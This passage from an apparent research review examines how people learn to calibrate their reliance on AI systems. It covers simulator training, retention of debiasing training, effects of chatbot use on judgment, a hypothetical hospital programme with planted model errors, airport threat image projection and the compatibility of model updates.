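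Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, turned this idea into a procedure. They assume a person starts with a rough rule for when to rely on the AI. After working through an example and seeing how the AI did, she applies the lesson to similar cases and keeps her old rule for the rest. An algorithm can then choose a small set of examples that should correct as many bad reliance decisions as possible, leaving out examples of weaknesses that people already expect.

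They tested the method with online workers on questions that required combining several pieces of text. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples performed better afterwards, but they may also have been more capable or attentive, and would then have done better anyway. A weakness of teaching by example is that learners can draw the wrong lesson. Someone who sees the AI fail on a question about a film director may conclude that it is bad at films when it is actually bad at comparing dates.

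*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to teach people rules, stated in words, for when to rely on an AI. An algorithm looks for groups of similar cases in which people should rely on the AI more or less than they do. An LLM then describes each group by contrasting it with cases outside it, and people learn these rules before they start work. In studies of object detection and question answering, the researchers found that this training can make people and AI more accurate together.

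Both methods fit the AutoCAMS finding well. If people learn about particular failures, it makes sense to show them the ones their own system produces. The examples can also include cases where people underrate the AI, so that the training corrects underreliance. But the trainer needs a large set of cases with known answers, and the errors have to cluster in a way that a person can recognise and use at work, such as "unreliable for patients with a pacemaker". The trainer also has to repeat the search whenever the model changes.

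### Simulators for drivers and clinicians

Simulators let people practise handling failures of automated driving that could kill someone on a real road. Payre, Cestac and Delhomme (2016), in *Fully Automated Driving*, had 69 drivers practise with a fully automated car in a simulator, half with simple practice and half with more elaborate practice. When the drivers later had to take back control in an emergency, those in the simple group who trusted the car more reacted more slowly. The researchers found no such link in the elaborate group.

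They suggest that better practice can reduce the harm from too much trust. The result is consistent with this but, like the finding on need for cognition, doesn't show that the two groups differ. Reacting faster is also a narrower skill than calibrated reliance, because a doctor reading a plausible summary first has to notice that something needs action, which a driver in an emergency already knows.

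In medicine, practising with a failing AI has been proposed more than it has been tested. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, argue that simulation centres should treat AI systems as participants in a scenario rather than as tools for running it. The paper opens with an imagined operation in 2030 in which a decision-support system recommends a step that some of the surgical team disagree with. Shaikh and Eppich point out that simulation lets trainers expose clinicians to AI errors and teach them to override bad advice without risk to patients. They report no trial of their proposal.

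A session based on Shaikh and Eppich's suggestions could use the chest-pain case. Before it starts, the trainer explains the AI's purpose and known limitations. The team then treats a simulated patient while the AI puts muscular pain at the top of its list. Afterwards, the trainer asks when each person first doubted the AI, whether they said so, and what the team did about it. Shaikh and Eppich also want scenarios in which clinicians dismiss useful advice. In another session, the AI would correctly flag a possible heart attack that the team had ruled out too early.

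Discussing the case as a group lets people practise working as a team, which AutoCAMS operators could not do because they worked alone. A nurse may notice an error and say nothing because she assumes the doctor has checked. Shaikh and Eppich cite research in which people in teams with an AI fell back on brief exchanges about the task and shared less information. They therefore want clinicians to practise asking an AI for information as well as judging what it gives unprompted. In the chest-pain case, a team member could ask the AI which dangerous conditions it had considered but ranked low.

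They also ask for the simulated AI to behave realistically, including in its delays, how it expresses uncertainty and the mistakes it typically makes. The mistakes probably matter most, given how specific the learning was in AutoCAMS, and here too the system's real ones are better than invented ones.

Measurement is another gap. Shaikh and Eppich note that simulation centres' established checklists for rating teamwork, such as one for anaesthetists' non-technical skills, cover how people work with each other, not whether someone was right to override an AI. They also call for studies that follow trainees from the simulator into clinics that use AI. Without such studies, a good performance in the simulator is weak evidence of how someone will perform on a ward.

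The physician trials with planted errors described earlier don't fill the gap, because they didn't compare doctors who had practised with such errors to doctors who hadn't.

### How far a simulated control room resembles work with an LLM

Working with AutoCAMS resembles everyday use of an LLM in that the aid is usually right, checking is optional, and other work competes for the person's attention. But several differences make it easier to learn from a failure in AutoCAMS than from one in an office or hospital.

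Operators find out quickly when they have followed bad advice, because the alarm light stays red after a wrong repair. Someone who accepts a false statement in an LLM's summary may hear about it weeks later or never. Without that feedback, people won't learn the lesson from real work, which strengthens the case for simulation. They also won't get regular reminders at work of what they learned in simulation.

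Checking is also easier in AutoCAMS than with an LLM. AutoCAMS has at most nine types of malfunction, and an operator can check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. In the 2012 experiments, those readings clearly contradicted the aid whenever it was wrong. An LLM can be wrong about a date, a dose, a quotation or the logic of an argument, and there is no complete list of things to check. The evidence may also be ambiguous, so a doctor who checks carefully could still reject a correct answer. More checking could hardly do harm in AutoCAMS, so the experiments can't show whether experience with failures makes people too suspicious when the evidence is less clear.

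The operators also knew how to do the job themselves. In the first experiment of 2012, they correctly identified between 81% and 87% of the faults before receiving any help. People often use an LLM for work they couldn't do alone, such as translating from a language they don't read. A simulated failure can show them that they need to check the output, but they may have no way to do so.

An LLM also performs many functions through one text box. AutoCAMS operators could tell the alarm from the diagnosis and adjust their trust in each. A person who asks a chatbot for a summary, a calculation and a list of references gets all three in the same confident prose. After finding a false reference, she may learn to check references but keep accepting the calculations. Or she may come to distrust everything the chatbot writes, as in the older studies where distrust spread. We can't tell from the AutoCAMS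 experiments which is more likely. A trainer could find out by planting one type of error during practice and several types in the test.

Manzey and colleagues add the limitation that laboratory experiments compress into a few hours what takes months or years at work. A student who knows she is in an experiment that will end by the afternoon has little time to become bored with checking.

AutoCAMS comes closer to the newer AI agents in one respect, because its aid can carry out tasks itself. In the first experiment of 2012, one version of the aid left the repair to the operator, another added a list of recommended actions, and a third carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. People with the third version accepted diagnoses faster, after about 21 seconds instead of 28. To check the most complicated faults fully, they had to intervene in the system and watch what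 happened, and they skipped more of these steps than the other groups. The groups were too small to show whether this led them to follow more wrong diagnoses. An organisation that has trained its staff with a chatbot should still not assume that they will check an agent's work as thoroughly.

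## How long the effects last

Most of the studies described so far tested people during training or shortly afterwards, and retests after even a few days are rare.

### Retests of people trained to work with AI

The clearest direct evidence on LLMs comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, which tested 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 in a French school. Two days before the test, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop. It explained how LLMs produce text and why they fail, then had pupils practise on topics that were not in the test. They predicted whether a given prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer, and changed the prompt if necessary.

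In the test, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but nobody told the pupils that three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
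| d′ for prompts (estimated from the averages) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| c for prompts (estimated from the averages) | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The workshop group asked follow-up questions roughly twice as often. They also seem to have become more willing to reject prompts in general and a little better at telling good prompts from bad ones, though the latter difference could be due to chance. Among pupils who used the suggested prompts, those from the workshop judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answer was correct, which is the result closest to calibrated trust.

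The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. A further 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker or less keen than the rest, their absence made the workshop look better. Pupils also took no test straight after the workshop, so we can't tell whether the effect had already begun to fade. The two-day follow-up is longer than the two hours for which Manzey's group tracked operators' checking after a failure, but it is short compared with a school year.

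Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell ran the other delayed test, retesting people after one week. Practice with undetected faults did not protect people against wrong diagnoses in the retest. Forgetting during the week could explain this, but the narrow learning that Bahner and colleagues found is a more likely reason.

Neither experiment says how people rely on AI months after a course. For longer delays, the evidence comes from training in related skills.

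### Debiasing games after two and three months

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for studies that tested debiasing training at least two weeks later or in a setting unlike the training. Of the 52 articles they screened, 12 qualified. All 12 tested retention, and only one also tested transfer. Their standard for transfer was strict. People had to behave differently in a realistic situation without knowing they were being tested. They excluded six articles that tested people only on new questions resembling the practised ones.

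Eleven of the 12 studies used games or training videos, and they covered much the same biases, mainly ones that matter to military intelligence analysts, such as confirmation bias and anchoring. Several studies also tested the same games, so the 12 studies are not fully independent evidence.

Morewedge and colleagues (2015) compared a game called *Missing* with a video about the same three biases: confirmation bias, the bias blind spot, and the habit of explaining behaviour by people's character rather than their circumstances. Korteling and colleagues report that both reduced all three biases, but the game reduced them more, and this difference remained eight weeks later. A second experiment compared another game and video, which also covered representativeness bias and projection bias, the tendency to assume that other people think as we do. Both still had an effect after 12 weeks, but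 by then the game was more effective than the video only against projection bias.

Other studies in the review found more mixed results for games. Rhodes and colleagues compared several games with a video on the same biases. In their first experiment, four of the five games outperformed the video eight weeks after training. In their second, two of three games outperformed it at first, but none did after 12 weeks. In another study of 301 people, the effects shrank within four weeks for those who had only a game or only a slideshow lecture, while those who had both kept the full benefit.

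The games let people make biased decisions, see the mistake and try again. That practice may explain why they worked better than videos, but another possible reason is that people pay more attention to a game. Practice with feedback doesn't guarantee a lasting effect, since Sherbino's 90-minute seminar included both and had no measurable effect three weeks later. His test required students to recognise a second injury on an X-ray. The tests in the game studies depended less on specialist knowledge, so a general rule about evidence could help people more on those tests.

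Rhodes and colleagues also showed a comparison group a video unrelated to bias. This group was less biased eight weeks later than immediately after the video, probably because they had learned something from taking the test.

On balance, debiasing training can keep some of its effect for two or three months, at least on questions like those people practised. None of the 12 studies followed people for longer than 12 weeks, and Korteling and colleagues argue that useful evidence would need at least a year of follow-up. They also suspect that researchers have run other retention studies, found no lasting effect and left them unpublished.

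### A hidden test in a business class

The most encouraging result in the review comes from its only study of transfer. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) trained students with *Missing*, a game that warns players about biases, teaches them which way each bias skews judgment, and gives feedback and coaching. Up to 52 days later, the students solved a business case modelled, like Carter Racing, on the Challenger launch, without being told that it was connected to the game. Trained students less often chose the tempting solution, which was to accept the hypothesis presented in the case, apparently because they had looked harder for evidence against it.

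The size of the benefit is unclear because Korteling and colleagues describe it in two different ways. They first write that trained students were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution, and later that the training transferred for about 19% of the students. If 60% of untrained students chose the inferior solution, a relative reduction of 19% would lower that figure to about 49%, while changing the choice of 19 students in every 100 would lower it to 41%.

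They also doubt that the students had become less biased in general. They think the students may have learned a trick of looking for disconfirming evidence whenever someone presents a hypothesis. The broader tendency to notice and remember what fits our beliefs could be as strong as before. This matters less to a trainer than to a psychologist who wants to know whether training changes the mind, because a trick that people apply unprompted, weeks later and on a different kind of problem, is what Croskerry hoped a cognitive forcing strategy would be.

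An AI's answer is also someone else's hypothesis, so the same trick might help a doctor look for evidence against a suggested diagnosis. But the students had only one case and a reason to analyse it well, while a busy doctor with a finished-looking answer may have neither advantage. A comparable test of AI training would wait until weeks after a course, plant an error in ordinary work as the reliance drills described earlier do, and compare trained staff with untrained staff.

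Self-reports are also a poor substitute for tests. Four weeks after training people on statistical biases, such as base-rate neglect, Aczel and colleagues asked them whether the course had changed their decisions. Of those who had practised spotting the same bias in different situations, 58% said they had since made a decision differently because of the training, compared with 32% of those who had just learned definitions and strategies. But on the test, the first group had improved only slightly on these biases taken together, and not detectably on any one of them.

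### Learning to judge claims

Judging news stories or health claims takes a skill similar to judging AI outputs, because people have to decide whether to believe a fluent statement. A popular way to train this skill is inoculation, in which people learn about misleading techniques or see weakened examples of them, in the hope that they will recognise such techniques later.

Trattner, who briefly reviews this research as background to his theory of checking, finds that inoculation and similar methods help people respond to false claims. But when researchers such as Maertens and colleagues (2021) measured how long the effects lasted, they found that they faded within weeks or months. Lessons on assessing claims about medical treatments had longer-lasting effects. Nsangi and colleagues (2020), who tested the lessons in schools, and Semakula and colleagues (2020), who tested them in a podcast,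 both still found a benefit a year later.

Training in specific rules had longer-lasting effects than warnings in these studies, perhaps because people can practise a rule whenever they read about a treatment. But the two groups of studies also differed in their audiences, materials and tests, so the contrast is at most a reason to favour specific rules when designing a course. The studies of specific rules do show that people can retain a skill of this kind for a year.

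People can benefit when an intervention's effect fades. Trattner cites a 2024 study by Lyons and colleagues in which an intervention made people more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate news. If that scepticism wore off, people would again believe more true stories as well as more false ones. Similarly, a course that kept people cautious about AI outputs for six months could have done lasting harm if it made them distrust correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

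### Four weeks of talking to a chatbot about the news

Working with a good AI may not teach these skills on its own. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people discussed news headlines and images with a chatbot. Their accuracy at telling real items from fake ones rose from about 60% to 90% during these discussions, but was back at 60% on new items without the chatbot.

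A later, longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), had 67 people attend sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged four new items alone. The chatbot could search the web and was instructed to persuade people of the right answer.

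The chatbot raised accuracy on the items under discussion by an average of 21 percentage points, but people didn't get better at judging items without it. Their accuracy at the start of the last session was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7). On new items shown straight after the conversations, accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Almost all of that fall came from people mistaking fake items for real ones. They recognised real items about as well as before, so they had become worse at telling real from fake, not more doubtful in general.

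Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may ultimately damage people's ability to detect misinformation. The larger fall is weak evidence of that, because it appeared just after people had used the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still expecting help. The scores from the start of each session better indicate what people retained, and they are consistent with no change. The study also had no comparison group. People who judged news for four weeks without a chatbot might have scored lower by the end too, because they were bored or the later items were harder.

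The evidence that people failed to improve is more convincing, since two studies had similar results. People may have failed to improve because they had little to do. When they started out wrong, they changed their answer in 81% of conversations. The researchers had also removed the items the chatbot got wrong in testing, so people had little chance to practise doubting it.

The style of the conversation may also matter. People tended to do better on fake items at the start of sessions if their chatbot asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.46) and worse if it gave the answer immediately (−0.31). But these comparisons were exploratory and covered many conversational strategies. The chatbot also responded to what people said, so those who already reasoned well may have led it to ask better questions.

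A correction to one particular belief can last much longer than these results might suggest. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen (2026) with 375 people who strongly believed a popular misconception about psychology. Some discussed it with an AI that argued against it, some read a textbook refutation, and others talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The AI's arguments worked best at first. Two months later, people in the first two groups still believed their misconception less than people in the neutral group.

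A conversation can change what someone thinks about one claim for at least two months, but even several may not improve their judgment of new claims. Similarly, staff who take a course on AI may remember for months that the model once invented a reference and still not know how to check a new kind of answer.

### What people pick up from using AI

After training, staff go back to using AI every day, and that experience can strengthen or undo what they learned. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university institute three times over about six months, without giving them any training. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%.

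Participants also worked on four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with constraints. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest, where participants' confidence in their solutions exceeded their accuracy by about 35 points. Hümmer and colleagues argue that the difficult part of working with AI is now verifying answers rather than producing them.

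That may well be true, but the study can't show that months of AI use caused the problem. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, not all the same people, so a rise in daily use could partly reflect who answered. There was no comparison group, and people are usually less accurate on harder problems whether or not they use AI. The gap between confidence and accuracy is also uncertain, because only people who had used ChatGPT rated whether its solution was correct, while the accuracy figures came from the answers respondents submitted. The surveys do show how quickly daily use can become normal, which leaves a course less time to establish a habit of checking before other habits form.

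An experiment by Vicente and colleagues (2025) gives stronger evidence that using an AI affects people after they stop using it. According to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 86 medical students classified simulated cases in which the diagnosis depended on the proportion of dark and light cells. One group practised without AI. The other had an AI that was right on most cases but always wrong when the cells were split 40 to 60. Both groups then worked without AI.

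| Unaided phase | Had practised with the AI | Had practised alone |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on cases the AI had got wrong | 26% | 1% |
| Errors on cases outside the AI's error pattern | about 0% | about 2% |
| Chose the answer that fitted the AI's bias on new, evenly split cases | 76% | 39% |

The students had learned the AI's mistake and applied it to new cases. The simplest explanation is that they had learned a slightly wrong rule for telling the two diagnoses apart, which would also explain why they did so well on the other cases.

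If an exercise repeats the same kind of planted error and nobody corrects it, trainees may absorb the error along with the correct answers. Trainers therefore have to reveal every planted error eventually, including those in tests. How long an absorbed error lasts is unclear from the experiment, because the delay between practice with the AI and the unaided phase is missing from the published summary.

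Feedback during practice may help, but it has not solved the problem. In Cabitza and Vicente's study, some students were told after each case whether they and the AI had been right. Later, without the AI, they correctly answered 56% of the cases with a hidden diagnostic sign, while students who had received only the AI's advice correctly answered 48%. But they did slightly worse on cases with familiar signs (74% against 78%), and the two groups' overall accuracy was about the same. The feedback may simply have made students more willing to answer "positive", which was the correct answer in every case with the hidden sign.

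Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested pupils only minutes after they had practised mathematics, so their classroom experiment doesn't show whether any effect of AI lasted until the next lesson, though people also cite it as evidence of lasting harm to learning. Pupils who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did much better during practice but worse on an exam without it, while pupils whose chatbot gave hints did about as well on the exam as those who had practised alone. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues show that the harm from the unrestricted chatbot becomes uncertain when the analysis allows properly for the small number of classrooms.

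There is little evidence from real work over longer periods. Budzyń and colleagues' (2025) observational study of colonoscopy found that doctors who had become used to AI detected fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. If AI use was the cause, hospitals have reason to worry, because a doctor who has lost skill at the task is also less able to catch the AI's errors. But an observational study can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients over the same period.

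### Why people forget, and why spacing helps

Part of what happens after a course is ordinary forgetting. Psychologists have a simple formula for it, which comes from a model of human thinking called ACT-R:

B = ln(Σ t^−d)

B is how strongly a person remembers something, such as the rule to ask which dose an LLM assumed. Each use of the rule adds a trace to memory, and t is the time since that use. A trace fades quickly at first and slowly later, and the exponent d sets how fast. The formula adds up what is left of every trace and takes the logarithm, so both frequent and recent use make the memory stronger.

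To turn B into a chance of remembering the rule when it is needed, the model compares it with a threshold:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B − threshold) / noise))

Suppose that d is 0.5, the threshold is −1 and the noise is 0.5, all values invented for illustration. One doctor practises the rule three times in a single day. Another also practises it three times: once on that day, once after 30 days and once after 60.

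| Practice | Test | Sum of t^−0.5 | B | Chance of remembering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times on day 0 | Day 90 | 0.105 + 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.316 | −1.15 | 42% |
| Days 0, 30 and 60 | Day 90 | 0.105 + 0.129 + 0.183 = 0.417 | −0.87 | 56% |
| Days 0, 30 and 60 | Day 150 | 0.082 + 0.091 + 0.105 = 0.278 | −1.28 | 36% |

On day 90, the doctor with spaced practice is ahead, but she last practised 30 days ago and the other doctor 90 days ago. If we test her 90 days after her last session too, on day 150, she is slightly behind the other doctor's day-90 result. With the formula in this form, spacing has no advantage of its own, and her lead on day 90 comes only from having practised more recently.

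Yet memory researchers do find that people remember material longer when they space out their practice. Pavlik and Anderson (2005) therefore changed the formula so that the trace left by practice fades faster if the memory was already strong. Reviewing a rule after an hour, while it is still fresh, adds a trace that soon disappears, while reviewing it after a month, when the person has begun to forget it, adds one that lasts. Trattner uses this version of the formula in his model.

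The example can be reworked with d no longer fixed. Suppose that each new trace fades at a rate of

d = 0.3 + 0.1 × (sum of what is left of the earlier traces)

with time in days. If the doctor practises three times at one-hour intervals, the rates for her three traces are 0.30, 0.56 and 1.10. If she leaves a month between sessions, they are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36. Ninety days after the last session, the chance of remembering is 47% with massed practice and 74% with spaced practice. The advantage is now real, though its size depends entirely on the numbers chosen. In Trattner's own simulations, three weekly sessions produced a median of only 1.6 percentage points more accuracy than the same practice in one session.

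The debiasing games offer some evidence from people. Clegg and colleagues had some participants play a game once and others play it twice, 10 or 12 days apart. Korteling and colleagues report that both groups did about equally well straight afterwards, and that the benefit of the second round appeared only after 12 weeks. In other studies, though, people who played twice did no better after eight weeks than people who played once. All of these studies compared more practice with less, so none isolates the effect of spacing.

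The formula illustrates how memory fades but does not predict reliance. A doctor can remember that she should ask which dose the LLM assumed and still skip the question because the last forty answers were fine. In the formula, every use of the rule strengthens memory of it. At work, a check that finds nothing wrong may also make her less likely to check next time.

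## Planning, repeating and judging a training programme

If people check less after checks that find nothing, a training programme has to keep supplying errors for them to find. The programme below is for a hypothetical hospital where 60 doctors use a language model that suggests diagnoses and next tests. It combines the methods with the best support, but no study described so far has tested the whole sequence.

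| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Collect the model's real errors | Inferred, because people learn the particular failures they meet |
| Choose which to plant | Supported by experiments with online workers, untested with doctors |
| Take a baseline, with a control group | Standard experimental method |
| Run scenarios with planted errors | Supported by experiments in a simulated control room, untested with language models |
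| Debrief | Untested for reliance on AI |
| Retest after six months | Inferred from retests of related skills |
| Decide on refreshers | Spacing inferred from memory research, timing untested |

### From real errors to a baseline

The team runs the model on past cases with a confirmed diagnosis, giving it only what the doctors knew at the time. Two senior doctors review every case where the model disagreed with the final diagnosis, because some of those outputs were reasonable given the information available. For each real error, they note how much harm it could have done and which document would have revealed it.

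The programme needs 52 wrong outputs: ten for each of three tests, twelve for practice, and ten of a kind that nobody practises, to measure transfer. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, the team has to run about 2,600 cases to find that many. If it is wrong in 0.1%, the team would need about 52,000, so it would have to write most of the errors itself, modelled on the few real ones.

Suppose the model makes four kinds of error: it ranks a dangerous condition too low, assumes something false about the patient, leaves out a finding from the record, or misreads a test result. The team has doctors practise catching the kinds that are common, harmful and detectable from evidence they can open in time. It leaves misread test results out of the training until after the final assessment, then teaches them to everyone.

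The team randomly assigns 30 doctors to train now and 30 to train after the last test. In the baseline test, each doctor judges 50 outputs, ten of them wrong, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes per output. Doubling the test to 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, would double the time. Under the assumptions used earlier, it would narrow the margin of error on the difference between the groups only from about ten percentage points to about nine.

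The baseline will probably show room for improvement. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students failed to spot wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios. If the baseline instead shows doctors rejecting many right outputs, the practice sessions need more cases where the model's output looks wrong but is right.

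### Scenarios and debriefing

The trained group attends three 90-minute sessions, two weeks apart. Each session starts with a briefing on what the model is for and where it is weak. The doctors then work through 16 outputs, four of them wrong. The exercise includes interruptions because automation bias is a particular danger under time pressure and high workload, as AHRQ notes. For each output, the doctors open the most relevant source, write down what it shows, compare that with the model's claim, and decide whether to use, edit or override the output.

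Raka and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for training people to use AI scribes. Trainees practise on both straightforward consultations, where the software performs well, and harder ones with several speakers or a rare illness. Trainers then compare the trainees' decisions with those of experts.

The last 40 minutes of each session are for debriefing. Raka and colleagues suggest using DEFT-AI, a structure for supervising clinicians' use of AI. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching. For the chest-pain case, it might go like this:

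1. Each doctor explains what she decided and how she reached that decision.
2. She says which sources she used, and the trainer compares her account with the software's log.
3. The trainer reveals the right diagnosis, shows where the record contradicted the model, and asks how the group responded to the wrong suggestion.
4. The group goes through a right output that somebody rejected in the same way.
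5. Each doctor writes down one check to try next time, and the cue that should remind her to do it.

The trainer also tells the group how often the model makes this mistake, so that one memorable failure doesn't seem typical. A good facilitator may be hard to find. Shaikh and Eppich point out that simulation educators know how to debrief human teams but have no training in spotting where trust in an AI went wrong. The debrief may also add little beyond the right answers. The hospital could test this by giving half the groups only the answers and a written explanation.

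### Retests and refreshers

All 60 doctors take a second test after the last session and a third six months later. The third is twice as long because it includes the held-back kind of error, so they take it in two sittings.

Suppose that straight after the course, trained doctors accept 30% of the wrong outputs and untrained doctors accept 60%. Six months later the figures are 42% and 58%, so the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 16. With a margin of error of about 11 points either way, the true gap could be anywhere from 5 to 27 points. If the hospital had decided in advance that a gap below ten points was too small, it should run a refresher now, because the true gap may already be below ten. The refresher takes only one 90-minute session, and the benefit would be long gone by the time a test this size could prove that the gap had closed.

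Each refresher uses new errors. It could also include a few cases that trainees work through without the model, since Raka and colleagues recommend spreading "AI-off" exercises across training to preserve independent skill. A new version of the model or a newly discovered kind of error should trigger a refresher even if the next one isn't due yet.

Once the untrained doctors have taken the course, the hospital no longer has a control group. It can still test whether refreshers help by giving the next one to a random half of the staff first and comparing the two halves a few months later.

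The tests take ten hours per doctor and the sessions four and a half. Over the six months, the tests account for 600 of the programme's 735 doctor-hours. Hospitals that use the same model could share this work by pooling their cases and results.

### How often the AI should be wrong

In the practice sessions, the model is wrong a quarter of the time, far more often than at work, because a session at the real error rate would usually contain no errors. Suppose a doctor sees 40 outputs a day. She will see about four wrong ones in a five-day week if the error rate is 2%, and one every 25 working days if it is 0.1%. At that lower rate, if a tenth of the errors are the kind she most needs to catch, she will see one of those about once in 250 working days, and may not notice it.

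Training with a high error rate can teach the wrong response. Suppose a warning sign, such as a suggested diagnosis that doesn't account for an abnormal test result, is five times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones. When a quarter of all outputs are wrong, an output with that sign is wrong 62% of the time, and rejecting it straight away is often sensible. At an error rate of 2%, it is wrong only 9% of the time, and at 0.1% only 0.5%. Doctors should therefore learn to treat the sign as a reason to check the output rather than reject it.

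The trainer should tell trainees that practice contains far more errors than real work, and give them the real error rate if anyone has measured it. A longer final exercise with only one or two errors would let them practise staying alert when nearly everything is right, though whether this helps is untested.

### Planting errors in live work

Between training sessions, a doctor with a very good model sees weeks of correct outputs. Airport screeners have the same problem, because real bombs hardly ever appear in hand luggage and people are worse at finding rare targets. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) attribute this poorer detection to a shift in how people respond, which in this report's terms is a change in c rather than d′. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts stored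 X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that the software usually adds fake threats to the images of between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a fake. If it was, she has to examine the bag again with the fake removed. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the fakes.

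Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these fakes, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of them also did better in covert tests, where testers tried to smuggle prohibited items through security. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had roughly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. This supports using projection to measure skill, but the study doesn't show that projection improves skill, because it had no comparison group of screeners who worked without it.

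It also takes a long time to measure one person fairly. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. Buser and colleagues found that, if the fakes were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, which took an average of 214 fakes. If a hospital planted errors in 3% of the 40 AI outputs a doctor sees each day, she would need about 178 working days to see 214 errors. The figures for judging AI outputs may differ, but a hospital that sent people for remedial training after a month would mostly be picking those who had been unlucky.

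Airports have safeguards that a hospital could copy. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the fictional threat images approved for use in the country. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners knew the software was monitoring them, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

The most important safeguard is to remove the fake before anyone acts on it, which is harder in a hospital. If a doctor accepted a planted error, the software would have to tell her at once and show her the real output before anything reached the record or the pharmacy. By then she might already have repeated the false diagnosis to a nurse, or she might continue to favour it. Unlike a bag, a patient with chest pain may also be unable to wait for a second look.

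A hospital should never plant errors in AI outputs during emergencies, or in outputs that staff can act on without clicking to accept them. Staff should know that errors are sometimes planted, and somebody outside the team should have the power to stop the practice. An ethics committee would need to decide what to tell patients. For most hospitals, having staff work through a few past cases at the start of a shift would be a safer way to keep them alert to errors, although they would know they were practising.

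Staff may also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and they judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the weapon onto a bag. A wrong dose pasted into an otherwise consistent summary could stand out in the same way, so the whole output should be consistent with the planted error.

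Buser and colleagues found that hit rates at the airport rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. Hit rates were also higher on the fakes than in the covert tests, where screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners may also wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake. Doctors could similarly relax after catching the day's planted error.

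The airport data don't include false alarms, so a hospital that copies the method should record how often doctors reject correct outputs. It should also tell them which errors it planted. If the model is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and the hospital plants 30 more errors, doctors who judge the model by all the errors they see will trust it far too little.

### When the model changes

An update to an AI can invalidate what users have learned about when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients, where she still trusts it.

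They tested the idea in a game in which online workers sorted shapes into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI. The AI's errors followed a pattern, such as failing on blue squares, and workers could learn the pattern because they saw the result of every decision. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed, but this earned nothing.

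After 75 of the 150 shapes, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better after the update if it introduced no new errors. If the errors moved to other shapes, workers did worse than they would have with the old AI.

The payments show how much money people can lose by relying on an old lesson. The table gives the expected earnings per 100 shapes if none of the new errors overlap with the old ones.

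| What the worker does | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the shapes the old AI got wrong | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Accepts everything | $0 | $1.00 |
| Rejects only the shapes the new AI gets wrong | – | $3.40 |

After such an update, a worker who remembered the lesson perfectly would earn less than one who had learned nothing. The workers could relearn quickly from the results they saw, but doctors seldom can.

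A hospital can look for this problem before an update by running both versions on its library of past cases. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In the example in the table, C is 65/80, or 0.81. In the paper, retraining models that predicted reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital on more data improved them, but their scores were only between 0.40 and 0.76. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper's formula doesn't match its description of when the score should be zero. But they support the view that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee compatibility.

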